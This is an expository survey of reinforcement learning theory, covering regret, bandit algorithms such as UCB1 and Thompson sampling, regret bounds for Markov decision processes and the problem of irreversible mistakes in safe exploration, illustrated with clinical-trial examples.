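# Regret minimization and safe exploration in reinforcement learning theory

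## Bandits, Markov decision processes and the definition of regret

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, the learner, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts what it does next. Reinforcement learning theory consists largely of proofs about how well the learner will do under stated assumptions. Theorists usually measure this by regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with a reference policy, typically the best one. A smaller literature, on safe exploration, covers learners that must also avoid certain harms while they still know little about their surroundings.

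### A question about patients

The oldest problem in this theory comes from medicine. In 1933 William R. Thompson published an article about how to allocate patients between two treatments when nobody knows which works better. If a trial commits in advance to giving each treatment to half the patients, it must keep assigning patients to both, even though the results halfway through may already favour one. Thompson proposed updating the allocation as results came in, so that the probability of giving the next patient a treatment equals the current probability that it is the better one. He never ran such a trial, but he hoped the method would bring a "considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment" (quoted in Berry, 2025, *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*).

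The statistician Herbert Robbins posed the same problem in 1952, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work, according to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (2019). Neither of them used the terms "arm" or "bandit". Those terms date from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals and people learn, commissioned a machine with two levers, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. It was a "two-armed bandit" because a slot machine with one lever is called a one-armed bandit.

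A multi-armed bandit is a problem with a fixed set of actions (the arms), each of which yields a random reward from its own unknown distribution. In each of *n* rounds, the learner picks one action and sees only that action's reward. It therefore has to divide its rounds between exploiting the action that looks best and exploring the ones it knows little about.

Berry gives a four-patient example in which a treatment's value to the current patient differs from its value to later ones. The patients arrive one after another, and at the start every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each of two treatments. Suppose the first treatment succeeds on patient 1 and fails on patient 2. Its estimated success rate is now one half, the same as the untried treatment's, so patient 3 has the same chance of recovery with either. The best plan still gives patient 3 the untried treatment, because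 the result will be more useful in choosing for patient 4. Under the best plan, five ninths of patients recover on average, compared with one half under any allocation that ignores the results. With 100 patients, the best plan's average rises to about 65%.

### Counting the loss

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered two coins of unknown bias and a reward of one dollar for every head. He measured a rule by how much less it earns per toss than always tossing the better coin, and attributed this loss to "ignorance of the true state of affairs". Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, used the name "regret", still in quotation marks, for the total loss over all rounds. They explained the problem with a slot machine and called clinical trials "a more worthy setting".

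Write $\mu_j$ for the mean reward of action $j$, $\mu^*$ for the largest of these means, $X_t$ for the reward in round $t$, and $T_n(j)$ for the number of times the learner has chosen action $j$ in $n$ rounds. The regret is

$$R_n = n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t\Big] = \sum_j (\mu^* - \mu_j)\,\mathbb{E}[T_n(j)].$$

The middle expression is the expected reward from always taking the best action, minus the learner's expected reward. The right-hand expression gives the same quantity by multiplying each inferior action's shortfall by the expected number of times the learner uses it, then adding the results. In a trial where a success has reward 1 and a failure has reward 0, regret is how many more patients are expected to fail treatment than if everyone had received the better one, which is the number Thompson wanted to keep small.

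If two treatments succeed 60% and 40% of the time, giving the better one to 1,000 patients produces 600 recoveries on average. Splitting the patients evenly produces an average of 500, with 300 from the better treatment and 200 from the worse, so its regret is 100. A learner that gives the worse treatment to 50 patients averages 590 recoveries (570 + 20), so its regret is 10.

Robbins analysed a rule that lies between these, now known as win–stay, lose–shift, which keeps the same option after a success and changes after a failure. With these success rates, it settles into giving the better treatment to 60% of patients, for a regret of about 80. This is only a small improvement on the even split because, although the rule responds to every result, each choice uses only the most recent one. Even after 900 patients, it still switches away from the better treatment whenever that treatment fails,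 which happens four times in ten.

So the loss under this rule grows by 8 for every further hundred patients, however long the trial runs. Robbins asked whether any rule could do better in the long run for every pair of success probabilities, and found one. His rule reserves rounds for each treatment at increasingly long intervals and otherwise uses whichever treatment has the higher average so far. The reserved rounds could be the perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) for one treatment and the round after each square for the other. They would take up 62 of the first 1,000 rounds but only about 2,000 of the first million. The learner keeps trying both treatments, so an unlucky start cannot mislead it permanently, yet the share of patients in reserved rounds approaches zero.

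Robbins's rule has sublinear regret, meaning that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero ($R_n/n \to 0$). Regret at a single time is not enough to show whether its growth is sublinear. For example, a learner that keeps giving the worse treatment to 5% of patients indefinitely has regret 10 after 1,000 patients, which looks good, but 10,000 after a million. If regret grew with the square root of *n* instead, it would rise from 10 to only about 316 over the same period. Even when regret is sublinear, losses may continue and their total may grow without limit, though more and more slowly.

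### When actions change the situation

In a bandit problem, the learner's choice does not affect its later options. For example, one patient's treatment does not alter the next patient's disease. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) leaves out reinforcement learning as a much more general problem. It is more general mostly because actions affect what the learner can do later.

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a medical example, in which the state might be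 a patient's vital signs and the action a choice of drug. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps states to actions, and its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average total reward it collects starting from state $s$. The optimal policy has the highest value, written $V^*(s)$.

Value includes later rewards as well as the immediate one. Suppose a patient comes in twice. A strong drug works 60% of the time at the first visit but leaves the patient so weak that the best treatment at the second visit works only 30% of the time. A mild drug works 50% of the time at the first visit, and the best treatment at the second then works 90% of the time. Starting with the strong drug has value 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, while starting with the mild one has value 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. A bandit learner that compared the drugs on first-visit results alone would settle on the strong one and average 0.5 fewer successes per patient, a loss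 it could not detect from its data.

Theorists study MDPs in two settings, and the difference matters a great deal for safety. In the episodic setting the learner acts in episodes, runs of a fixed length $H$, and after each one it goes back to a starting state. Each new patient in the two-visit example is a new episode. If the learner follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, which starts in state $s_1^k$, its regret over $K$ episodes is

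$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( V^*(s_1^k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \Big).$$

Choosing the strong drug for 100 patients in a row therefore gives a regret of 50. Each new episode starts afresh, however badly the last one went, and an episode can lose at most the reward available in $H$ steps.

In the continuing setting there is one unbroken run and no reset. A common definition of regret there compares the learner with the long-run average reward per step of the best policy, $\rho^*$:

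$$R_T = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

Here the learner has to live with wherever its actions have taken it. The comparison is with a policy that knew the MDP from the first step and never made the learner's early mistakes, so a mistake that lowers all later rewards shows up as a loss at every later step. (Some work on this setting discounts future rewards instead, so that a reward far ahead counts for less than one now.)

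### Guarantees on average, guarantees with high probability, and sample complexity

Regret depends on chance, since a learner can get a run of misleading early results. A bound on expected regret limits the average over this randomness. A high-probability bound has the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is at most $B$", where $\delta$ is a small number that the analyst picks.

Suppose that in 99 out of 100 trials a learner gives the worse treatment to 50 patients, and that in the remaining trial it gets stuck and gives the worse treatment to all 1,000. If each use of the worse treatment adds 0.2 to the regret, the regret is 10 in an ordinary trial and 200 in the bad one. The expected regret is 11.9, which is still close to 10. A bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ has to cover the bad trial only if $\delta$ is below 1%, so a 95% bound can miss it too.

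Sample complexity is the amount of experience needed to find a policy within a chosen distance of the best one, with a chosen probability. It is useful when the speed of learning matters and the reward collected along the way does not. Theorists usually state it in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form. As Steier defines it, an algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC if, after a specified number of episodes $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$, it outputs a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal ("approximately") with probability at least $1-\delta$ ("probably").

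Suppose the doctors want to be 95% sure of choosing a treatment less than 20 percentage points worse than the best. They can give each of the two treatments to 75 patients and keep the one with more successes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true mean, the chance of a wrong pick is below 5% whenever the true gap is 20 points or more, so 150 patients are enough. If the success rates are 60% and 40%, about 15 fewer of those patients recover than if all had received the better treatment, a loss that the PAC guarantee does not measure.

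A PAC guarantee on the policy returned after $N$ episodes places no limit on what the learner does during those episodes. Steier is therefore only half right to recommend PAC guarantees over regret for settings where mistakes have serious consequences, such as clinical trials and self-driving cars, on the grounds that regret is an average-case measure suited to settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable. Uniform-PAC algorithms, which Steier credits to Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, have a stronger guarantee that does cover the learning period. It bounds the number of episodes that fall short of optimal by more than $\varepsilon$, for every $\varepsilon$ at once. Since these bounds cover every size of shortfall, they can be combined to bound the total, so a uniform-PAC guarantee implies a high-probability regret bound. But limiting the number of bad episodes doesn't ensure that none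 of them does serious harm.

A notorious medical trial illustrates the conflict between treating patients well and learning which treatment is better. The trial, described in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023), was an early one that adapted its allocation to results, and its patients were critically ill babies. Eleven babies received the new treatment, ECMO, and all survived. One received the conventional treatment and died. By the standard of regret the trial did very well, but a comparison group of one baby persuaded few people, and researchers ran a second trial with fixed randomization. Clinicians still cite the first trial as a reason not to adapt, and Robertson and colleagues find that the method remains rare in practice despite the extensive theoretical attention it has received since Thompson.

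### What comes with the formula

Regret is a difference between two sums of rewards, so judging a learner by it assumes the rewards are correct. In a trial, the reward is whatever outcome the investigators record. Berry describes trials of spinal implants in which the regulator required 24 months of follow-up, while the first measurements came after six weeks. A learner that used the six-week result as its reward could have very low regret and still favour the implant that does worse after two years.

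Summing rewards also makes losses interchangeable, so ten losses of 1 count the same as one loss of 10. If successes score 1 and failures 0, a patient who dies counts the same as one who merely fails to improve. A designer can assign death a larger penalty, but enough small gains elsewhere will still outweigh it.

A learner that explores accepts a loss now because what it learns will bring gains later, and how much loss is worth accepting depends on how many decisions remain. In medicine, that means how many patients are still to come, including those who fall ill after the trial. Anscombe and Colton independently built this number into their models as the "patient horizon". Berry contrasts coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, with Tay–Sachs disease, which affects fewer than 50 newborns a year there. A large randomized trial may be sensible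 for coronary artery disease but indefensible for Tay–Sachs.

Exploration accepts a loss now in exchange for gains later. In Thompson's setting, the patients who bear the loss are not the ones who benefit. The exchange also requires that the gains still be available later, which may not hold in MDPs that contain traps, states from which no later behaviour can recover the value lost by entering them.

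How much can a learner still guarantee when some errors cannot be undone, or when the reward it receives differs from the one its designers intended? Why did both cases receive little attention in a theory that began with concern about harm to patients?

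## How algorithms achieve low regret and how the best rates were found

Robbins's rule achieves sublinear regret by trying both treatments on a fixed timetable, which is the same whether their success rates differ by one percentage point or by fifty. Lai and Robbins observed that the best timetable depends on the success rates, which the doctors don't know, and looked for a rule that would set it from the results as they came in. Their solution relied on optimism, as do most of the algorithms in this section. An optimistic algorithm chooses the action whose value could be highest given the data so far.

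### Optimism in a bandit

The simplest version is UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", which comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It applies to rewards between 0 and 1. The learner first plays every arm once. After that, in each round, it gives every arm a score and plays the arm with the highest one:

$$\text{score}_j(t) = \bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}}.$$

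Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the average reward from arm $j$ so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the learner has played it, and $t$ is the current round. The square root is the bonus, and its size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that for any given number of plays, the chance that an arm's true mean lies above its score is at most $t^{-4}$. So the score is about as high as the true mean could plausibly be. The constant is partly a matter of convenience, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, uses 3/2 where Auer and colleagues use 2.

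Suppose that after 1,000 rounds one arm has averaged 0.6 over 990 plays and the other has averaged 0.4 over only 10. The first scores about 0.72 and the second about 1.58, so UCB1 plays the second despite its lower average. If that average stays at 0.4, UCB1 will play the second arm about 130 times in a row before its bonus shrinks enough for the first to score higher. An arm that has never been played has an infinite bonus, so it always scores highest, whatever playing it might do.

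UCB1 would have returned to the neglected arm much sooner, so it would not get into this position on its own. If the averages hold steady at 0.6 and 0.4, the two arms' scores are equal when the worse arm has had about 130 of the 1,000 plays. In the trial with success rates of 60% and 40%, those 130 plays give a regret of about 26, compared with 100 for an even split and about 80 for win–stay, lose–shift.

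The logarithm in the bonus stops the learner from dropping an arm for good. While an arm is unused, its $n_j$ stays the same and $\ln t$ grows, so its score eventually becomes the highest again. Robbins's reserved rounds had the same purpose, but UCB1 goes much longer between trials of a clearly bad arm than between trials of a nearly optimal one.

Thompson's 1933 proposal, now called Thompson sampling or posterior sampling, explores through random draws instead of a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution, called the posterior, for each arm's success rate and updates it after every result. In each round it draws one value from each posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. The same two arms had 4 successes in 10 plays and 594 in 990. If the learner assumed at the start that every success rate was equally likely, Thompson sampling has about a one in ten chance of playing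 the poorly known arm next, whereas UCB1 is certain to play it.

### Why the regret grows only logarithmically

Regret comes only from plays of inferior arms, so the proof for UCB1 only has to show that these are rare. Take an arm $j$ whose mean is $\Delta_j$ below the best. UCB1 can choose it only if at least one of these things is true:

- the best arm's rewards have been so low that even its score is below its true mean;
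- arm $j$'s rewards have been so high that its average exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus;
- the learner has played arm $j$ so few times that twice its bonus is more than $\Delta_j$.

If none of them is true, arm $j$'s score is at most its true mean plus twice the bonus. That sum is no more than the best arm's true mean, which is below the best arm's score, so UCB1 plays a different arm.

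Misleading runs of rewards are rare. Auer and colleagues add up their probabilities over all rounds and all possible numbers of plays, and find that they cause at most $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3, plays of arm $j$ on average. The remaining cause is a shortage of data, and this ends after a definite number of plays. Over $T$ rounds, twice the bonus is no more than $\Delta_j$ once $n_j \geq 8\ln T/\Delta_j^2$. Multiplying the number of plays by the shortfall and adding over the inferior arms gives

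$$R_T \leq \sum_{j:\,\Delta_j>0} \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_j} + \Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_j \Delta_j.$$

This is a bound on expected regret, so a single run can do much worse. For success rates of 60% and 40%, the bound is about 277 after 1,000 patients and 553 after a million. The bound is useless for 1,000 patients, because giving all of them the worse treatment would lose only 200 successes on average. Doing the same with a million patients would lose 200,000, so 553 is a strong guarantee.

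A learner can also explore at random. If it does so in a fixed share of rounds, its regret is linear, but Auer and colleagues proved that regret is logarithmic if the share falls in proportion to $1/t$. To set that share, the designer needs to know in advance how small the gap between the best arm and the next best could be. They also simulated 100,000 plays on seven bandits with two or ten arms. Random exploration usually did best when they tuned it to each bandit, and got rapidly worse when they did not. UCB1-Tuned, a variant that accounts for how much each arm's rewards vary, was comparable in most cases without that tuning, though they could not prove a regret bound for it.

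### Lower bounds, and when a problem counts as solved

Lai and Robbins had already proved in 1985 that no rule can beat logarithmic growth if it does reasonably well on every problem. The condition is necessary because a doctor who always prescribes treatment A has zero regret whenever A is better. Lai and Robbins excluded such rules by requiring that regret grow more slowly than any power of $T$ (slower than $T^{0.1}$, $T^{0.01}$ and so on), whatever the true means. For any rule that meets this requirement,

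$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{R_T}{\ln T} \;\geq\; \sum_{j:\,\Delta_j>0} \frac{\Delta_j}{I_j}.$$

$I_j$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between arm $j$'s rewards and the best arm's. It measures how quickly results from arm $j$ would rule out that it is as good as the best arm. For success rates $p$ and $q$ it is $p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, which is about 0.081 for 40% and 60%. So in the long run, about $12.3\ln T$ patients have to receive the worse treatment. In a trial of a million patients, that is about 170, for a regret of 34.

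The proof compares the real trial with an imaginary one in which the worse treatment is slightly better than the other, so a good rule would give it to nearly everyone. The learner can only tell the two trials apart by using that treatment. After $m$ uses, the results it typically sees in the real trial are about $e^{mI}$ times less likely in the imaginary one. If $m$ is well below $\ln T/I$, this factor is well below $T$. So a rule that uses the treatment this rarely in the real trial would, with probability well above $1/T$, also use it this rarely in the imaginary one and lose an amount proportional to $T$. Its expected loss in the imaginary trial would then grow like a power of $T$, which would violate the condition.

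Researchers can stop looking for improvements when the best regret guarantee matches the lower bound. Until then, there may be a better algorithm, a better analysis of an existing one, or a higher lower bound to find. How closely the two must match is a matter of convention. According to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), UCB1 "is said to *solve*" the bandit problem because it matches the Lai–Robbins bound up to a constant factor. With success rates of 60% and 40%, UCB1's guarantee grows as $40\ln T$ and the lower bound as about $2.5\ln T$, so that factor is about 16.

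Some algorithms match the constant in the Lai–Robbins bound. Lai's 1987 paper *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* presented a simpler class of rules with upper confidence bounds and proved them optimal as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The later kl-UCB algorithm, which Maillard, Munos and Stoltz analysed with colleagues, builds its confidence bounds from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its regret guarantee holds for any finite number of rounds and approaches the Lai–Robbins bound as the number of rounds grows.

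The Lai–Robbins formula may not become a valid lower bound on regret until after many rounds. *The True Shape of Regret in Bandit problems* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) plots Thompson sampling's average regret over 500 runs against the formula, on six arms with success rates from 0.5% to 5%. After 2,000 rounds the formula gives about 124, but picking arms at random would give a regret of only about 53.

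The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee over a class of problems for a given number of rounds $T$. With $K$ arms, it is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Detecting a gap of $\Delta$ between the arms' mean rewards takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ plays of each arm. A learner has only about $T/K$ plays per arm, so a gap of about $\sqrt{K/T}$ is just too small to detect. Choosing a wrong arm for $T$ rounds then gives a regret of about $T\sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}$. This gap size is the hardest case because larger gaps are easier to detect and smaller ones add less regret per round.

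The square-root and logarithmic rates are consistent because they rest on different assumptions. If the success rates stay fixed as $T$ grows, regret eventually grows like $\ln T$. The minimax rate instead allows a different worst case for each $T$, with a smaller gap as $T$ increases. For example, with a gap of 0.001 and a million rounds, UCB1's logarithmic bound is about 110,000, but a learner that never played the best arm would have a regret of only 1,000.

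Koehler (2026) gives the lower bound in *Lecture 4* and notes that UCB1 guarantees worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. According to *Little Exploration is All You Need* (2023), Audibert and Bubeck were the first to remove the extra logarithmic factor, in 2009. Their algorithm, MOSS, has poor regret on some individual problems, but the algorithms in *Optimally Confident UCB* (2015) avoid this defect. Removing the factor took seven years, and the practical gain was small, since $\sqrt{\ln T}$ is less than 4 for a million rounds.

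### The same question in Markov decision processes

In an MDP the learner also has to find out where its actions lead, and random exploration can take far too long. For example, a corridor might have 20 states and a reward at the far end. In each state, one action leads forward and the other leads back to the start. A learner that chooses at random reaches the reward about once in a million attempts.

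Kearns and Singh's E3 algorithm was an early solution with a proof. It marks a state as "known" once the learner has tried every action there often enough to trust its estimates, and it plans either to collect reward among the known states or to reach an unknown one. R-max, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, does both with a single optimistic plan, computed as if every action with too few trials yielded the maximum reward from then on. In the corridor, this draws the learner steadily forward. Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis analysed such algorithms by their sample complexity, the number of steps on which the learner does noticeably worse than optimal.

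E3 and R-max reach an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of steps that grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) showed in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that this corresponds to regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$, since an average loss of $\varepsilon$ per step over $T = 1/\varepsilon^3$ steps adds up to $T^{2/3}$. For a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, while the best rate, $\sqrt{T}$, gives 1,000, so algorithms with good sample complexity could still have regret well above the best possible.

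Jaksch and colleagues brought the dependence on $T$ down to $\sqrt{T}$ with an algorithm called UCRL2, for the continuing setting without resets. UCRL2 works in phases:

1. From its counts so far, the learner estimates the mean reward and the transition probabilities for each action in each state.
2. It forms the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given these estimates.
3. From this set it picks the MDP in which the best policy would earn the most per step, and computes a nearly optimal policy for it.
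4. It follows this policy until it has doubled its count for some action in some state, and then starts again.

If the true MDP is in the plausible set, the reward predicted under the optimistic MDP is at least as high as the best policy can earn. So regret is at most the predicted reward minus the reward collected, plus a small planning error. When the prediction is too high, the learner must be visiting states where its estimates are wrong, and each visit improves them. The learner waits for a visit count to double before changing its policy, which keeps the number of changes small. This matters because a policy may need many steps to reach the part of the MDP where high reward was predicted.

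The guarantee depends on the diameter $D$. For each pair of states, take the average time to get from one to the other under the fastest policy for that trip; $D$ is the largest of these times. It matters because an exploratory action can land the learner in a bad region from which it takes up to $D$ steps to return (a finite diameter assumes there is always a way back). With $S$ states and $A$ actions, UCRL2's regret is at most

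$$34\cdot DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some MDP.

With $S=20$, $A=4$, $D=10$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$, the upper bound is 400,000 and the lower bound about 28,000, before constants and logarithms. (The lower-bound theorem requires at least ten actions and a larger diameter, so the second number only illustrates the scale.) The ratio between them is $\sqrt{DS}$, about 14, which was the gap in 2010. The constants make a bigger difference than this gap. With constants and logarithms included and $\delta=0.05$, the upper bound is about 56 million, but a learner can lose at most 1 million in a million steps. The bound becomes informative only after about 4.7 billion steps.

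### Removing the extra factors

In the episodic setting, the episode length $H$ replaces the diameter $D$ in the bounds because the agent is reset after each episode. UCRL2's analysis then gives a regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, where $T$ is the total number of steps. This exceeds the lower bound, which is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) removed this factor with an algorithm called UCBVI.

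UCBVI plans backwards from the last step of the episode. At step $h$ it gives each action in each state the score

$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') + b(s,a),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the estimated transition probability, $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest score available in the next state, and $b$ is a bonus that shrinks as the learner gathers data. It never lets a score exceed $H$, which is the most an episode can pay, and an action that the learner has never tried in a state scores exactly $H$.

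The factor $\sqrt{S}$ disappears because UCBVI's bonus only has to cover error in the expected value of the next state. UCRL2 instead allows for error in all $S$ transition probabilities for each action in every state, and these take more data to estimate than a single expected value.

UCBVI removes the factor $\sqrt{H}$ by basing its bonus on the variance it estimates from the data. A more cautious bonus uses only the fact that the value of the next state lies between 0 and $H$, so it allows for a variance of $H^2$ at each step and $H^3$ over an episode. By the law of total variance, however, the variances along an episode add up to no more than the variance of its total reward, which is at most $H^2$ because the total reward is at most $H$. Regret depends on the square root of the summed variances, so replacing $H^3$ by $H^2$ reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

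With $S=20$, $A=4$, $H=10$ and a million steps, removing the factor $\sqrt{S}$ reduces the leading term from 400,000 to about 89,000, and the variance-based bonus reduces it further to about 28,000. The complete bound also has a term of order $H^2S^2A$, which is 160,000 here and exceeds the leading term until about 32 million steps. The bound that Azar and colleagues proved therefore has the right rate only when the learner has a lot of data.

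Their analysis also assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode. Often they aren't. A drug may affect a patient differently at the second visit than at the first, even if the vital signs are identical. When transitions can differ by step, the learner has $H$ times as many probabilities to estimate, and the minimax rate over $K$ episodes rises from $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ to $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. (From here on $K$ counts episodes, not arms, and $T = KH$.)

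For this harder case, several algorithms achieved the rate once the number of episodes $K$ was large enough. Researchers call this threshold the burn-in cost. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected the thresholds in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. The list below gives some of them, with their values for 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

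| Algorithm | Episodes before the guarantee matches the lower bound | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | $S^3AH^3$ | 32 million |
| EULER (2019) | $S^2AH^3(\sqrt{S}+\sqrt{H})$ | 12 million |
| UCB-Adv (2020) | $S^6A^4H^{27}$ | $1.6\times10^{37}$ |
| UCBMQ (2021) | $SAH^5$ | 8 million |
| MVP (2021) | $S^3AH$ | 320,000 |

Zhang and colleagues proved that a modified version of MVP, an optimistic algorithm with variance-based bonuses, has no burn-in cost. Its regret is of order

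$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\; HK\Big\}$$

for every $K \geq 1$, up to logarithms, and this matches the lower bound throughout. $HK$ is all the reward there is to lose. It is the smaller term for the first $SAH$ episodes, 800 in the example, so on the hardest problems no algorithm can promise much better than losing a constant share of everything during that time.

The proof was difficult because the learner computes its values from the same data as its transition estimates, so errors in the two can be correlated. Earlier proofs allowed for every value function the learner might have computed, which required far more samples than there are states. Zhang and colleagues instead tracked how many times each visit count had doubled, a record they call a profile. There are few enough possible profiles for the proof to cover each one separately.

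The result also gives the best sample complexity, $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and Steier treats finite MDPs as resolved. They are resolved in the same sense that UCB1 solved the bandit problem. The theorem multiplies $SAH^3K$ by the fifth power of a logarithm. For 100,000 episodes of the example, with $\delta=0.05$, this raises the bound by a factor of about 2,000, to far more than the total reward. The theorem establishes how the difficulty grows with the number of states, actions and steps, but a hospital could not use it to predict its losses.

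### Posterior sampling reaches the same rate

Thompson's idea carries over directly to MDPs. At the start of each episode, the learner draws an MDP from its posterior, computes the best policy for that MDP and follows it until the episode ends, without needing exploration bonuses. The method worked well in practice, but for years its proven regret bounds were worse than those of the optimistic algorithms. The first analysis to allow any prior gave a bound of order $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ for transitions that are the same at every step, which is $\sqrt{SH}$ times the minimax rate. Sharper results needed special priors or changes to the algorithm.

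In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that the unmodified algorithm attains $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, again up to logarithms, when transitions can differ by step. The proof starts from the fact that, given the data so far, the sampled MDP and the true one have the same probability distribution. The best achievable value is therefore the same in both on average, so the expected regret in an episode equals how much better, on average, the learner's policy does in the sampled MDP than in the true one. To bound the effect of differences between the two MDPs' transitions, Goo and Hong compared each set of transitions with the frequencies the learner had observed. This left one awkward term, which they controlled by showing that it can be large only where the regret they were already counting is large.

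Their theorem has an additional term of order $S^2AH^2$, which dominates for the first 320,000 episodes of the example, so it does not cover small samples as Zhang and colleagues' does. It also concerns Bayesian regret, an average over MDPs drawn from the learner's own prior. The theorem allows any prior, including one in which observations in one state are informative about another, but its guarantee does not extend to a learner whose prior is wrong, whereas UCBVI's guarantee needs no prior. For MDPs whose transitions are the same at every step, Goo and Hong's bound still holds but is a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ larger than the best possible rate.

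Once the upper and lower bounds for a problem match, researchers tend to look for matching bounds in a more general version. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave the learner $M$ known reward functions and asked for a nearly optimal policy for each. Learning the policies one at a time would take $M$ times as many episodes as learning one. Their algorithm shares the data and needs only about $\log M$ times as many, which is the best possible up to further logarithms unless $M$ is enormous. They mention safety as an objective that a reward might express, but their PAC guarantee does not cover the learning period.

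## The assumption that every mistake can be undone

UCRL2's regret bound contains the diameter $D$, and UCBVI's contains the episode length $H$. Each limits how much reward a single mistake can lose, because the learner can either get back to a good state within $D$ expected steps or start again after at most $H$ steps. Without such a limit, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret.

### Two drugs and one patient

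Suppose a doctor treats one patient for $T$ days and has to start with drug A or drug B. One drug cures the patient, and the reward is 1 on every remaining day. The other destroys the patient's liver, and the reward is 0 on every remaining day, whatever the doctor does next. There are two possible environments, which differ only in which drug is the cure, so the doctor has no data to distinguish them before the first dose.

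A learner that starts with A with probability $p$ has expected regret $(1-p)T$ if A is the cure and $pT$ if B is. These add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. The worst-case regret is therefore linear in $T$, at least 500 over 1,000 days and 5,000 over 10,000 days. The first dose reveals which drug was the cure, but by then the learner can't use the information. In a bandit, the same wrong choice would add at most 1 to the regret, because the next round offers both drugs again.

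Delaying the decision doesn't help. Suppose there is only one drug, which either cures the patient or destroys the liver, and an untreated patient has a reward of ½ per day. Let $\tau$ be the number of days the learner waits before giving the drug, with $\tau = T$ if it never does. The regret is $\tau/2$ if the drug is a cure and $(T-\tau)/2$ if it is a poison. The learner sees the same thing in both environments while it waits, so $\tau$ has the same distribution in both. The two expected regrets therefore add up to $T/2$, and at least one of them is $T/4$ or more. A learner that never gives the drug is perfectly safe, but if the drug is a cure, it loses half the reward it could have earned.

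The argument assumes that the learner can't predict the reaction without trying the drug. It would fail if the learner had a blood test that predicts the reaction, or a colleague who has seen the drug used.

### What happens to a trapped learner in the standard theory

Jaksch and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the MDP is communicating, with a finite diameter. Work on safe exploration usually calls such environments "ergodic". In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally explain this to mean that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that theorists present the assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in practice, where a crashed robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own.

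This assumption rules out trapped learners, so the theory doesn't cover them. In the two-drug problem the diameter is infinite, so UCRL2's bound is infinite too and doesn't limit the loss. The bound can be uninformative even when the diameter is finite. If the ruined liver had a one-in-a-million chance of recovering each day, the MDP would be communicating, with a diameter of about a million. UCRL2's bound would then exceed the maximum possible total reward until $T$ was well past $D^2$, or about a trillion days.

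Resets make the two-drug problem easy. The learner may pick the wrong drug in episode 1, but it picks the right one in every later episode, so its total regret is at most $H$ however many episodes follow, even if the first patient dies. Optimistic algorithms will readily try a fatal drug because, until someone has tried it, they value it as highly as perfect health. The regret formula also leaves out the cost of the reset itself, which in the helicopter example is the price of a new helicopter.

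Another approach keeps the traps but compares the learner, at each moment, only with the best policy from its current situation. After the wrong drug, every policy earns 0, so the learner has no shortfall. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) use a criterion of this type in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and point out that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally". Kakade's sample complexity has the same feature in the continuing setting. Giving the wrong drug on the first of 1,000 days adds 1,000 to the regret but only one to Kakade's count of bad steps.

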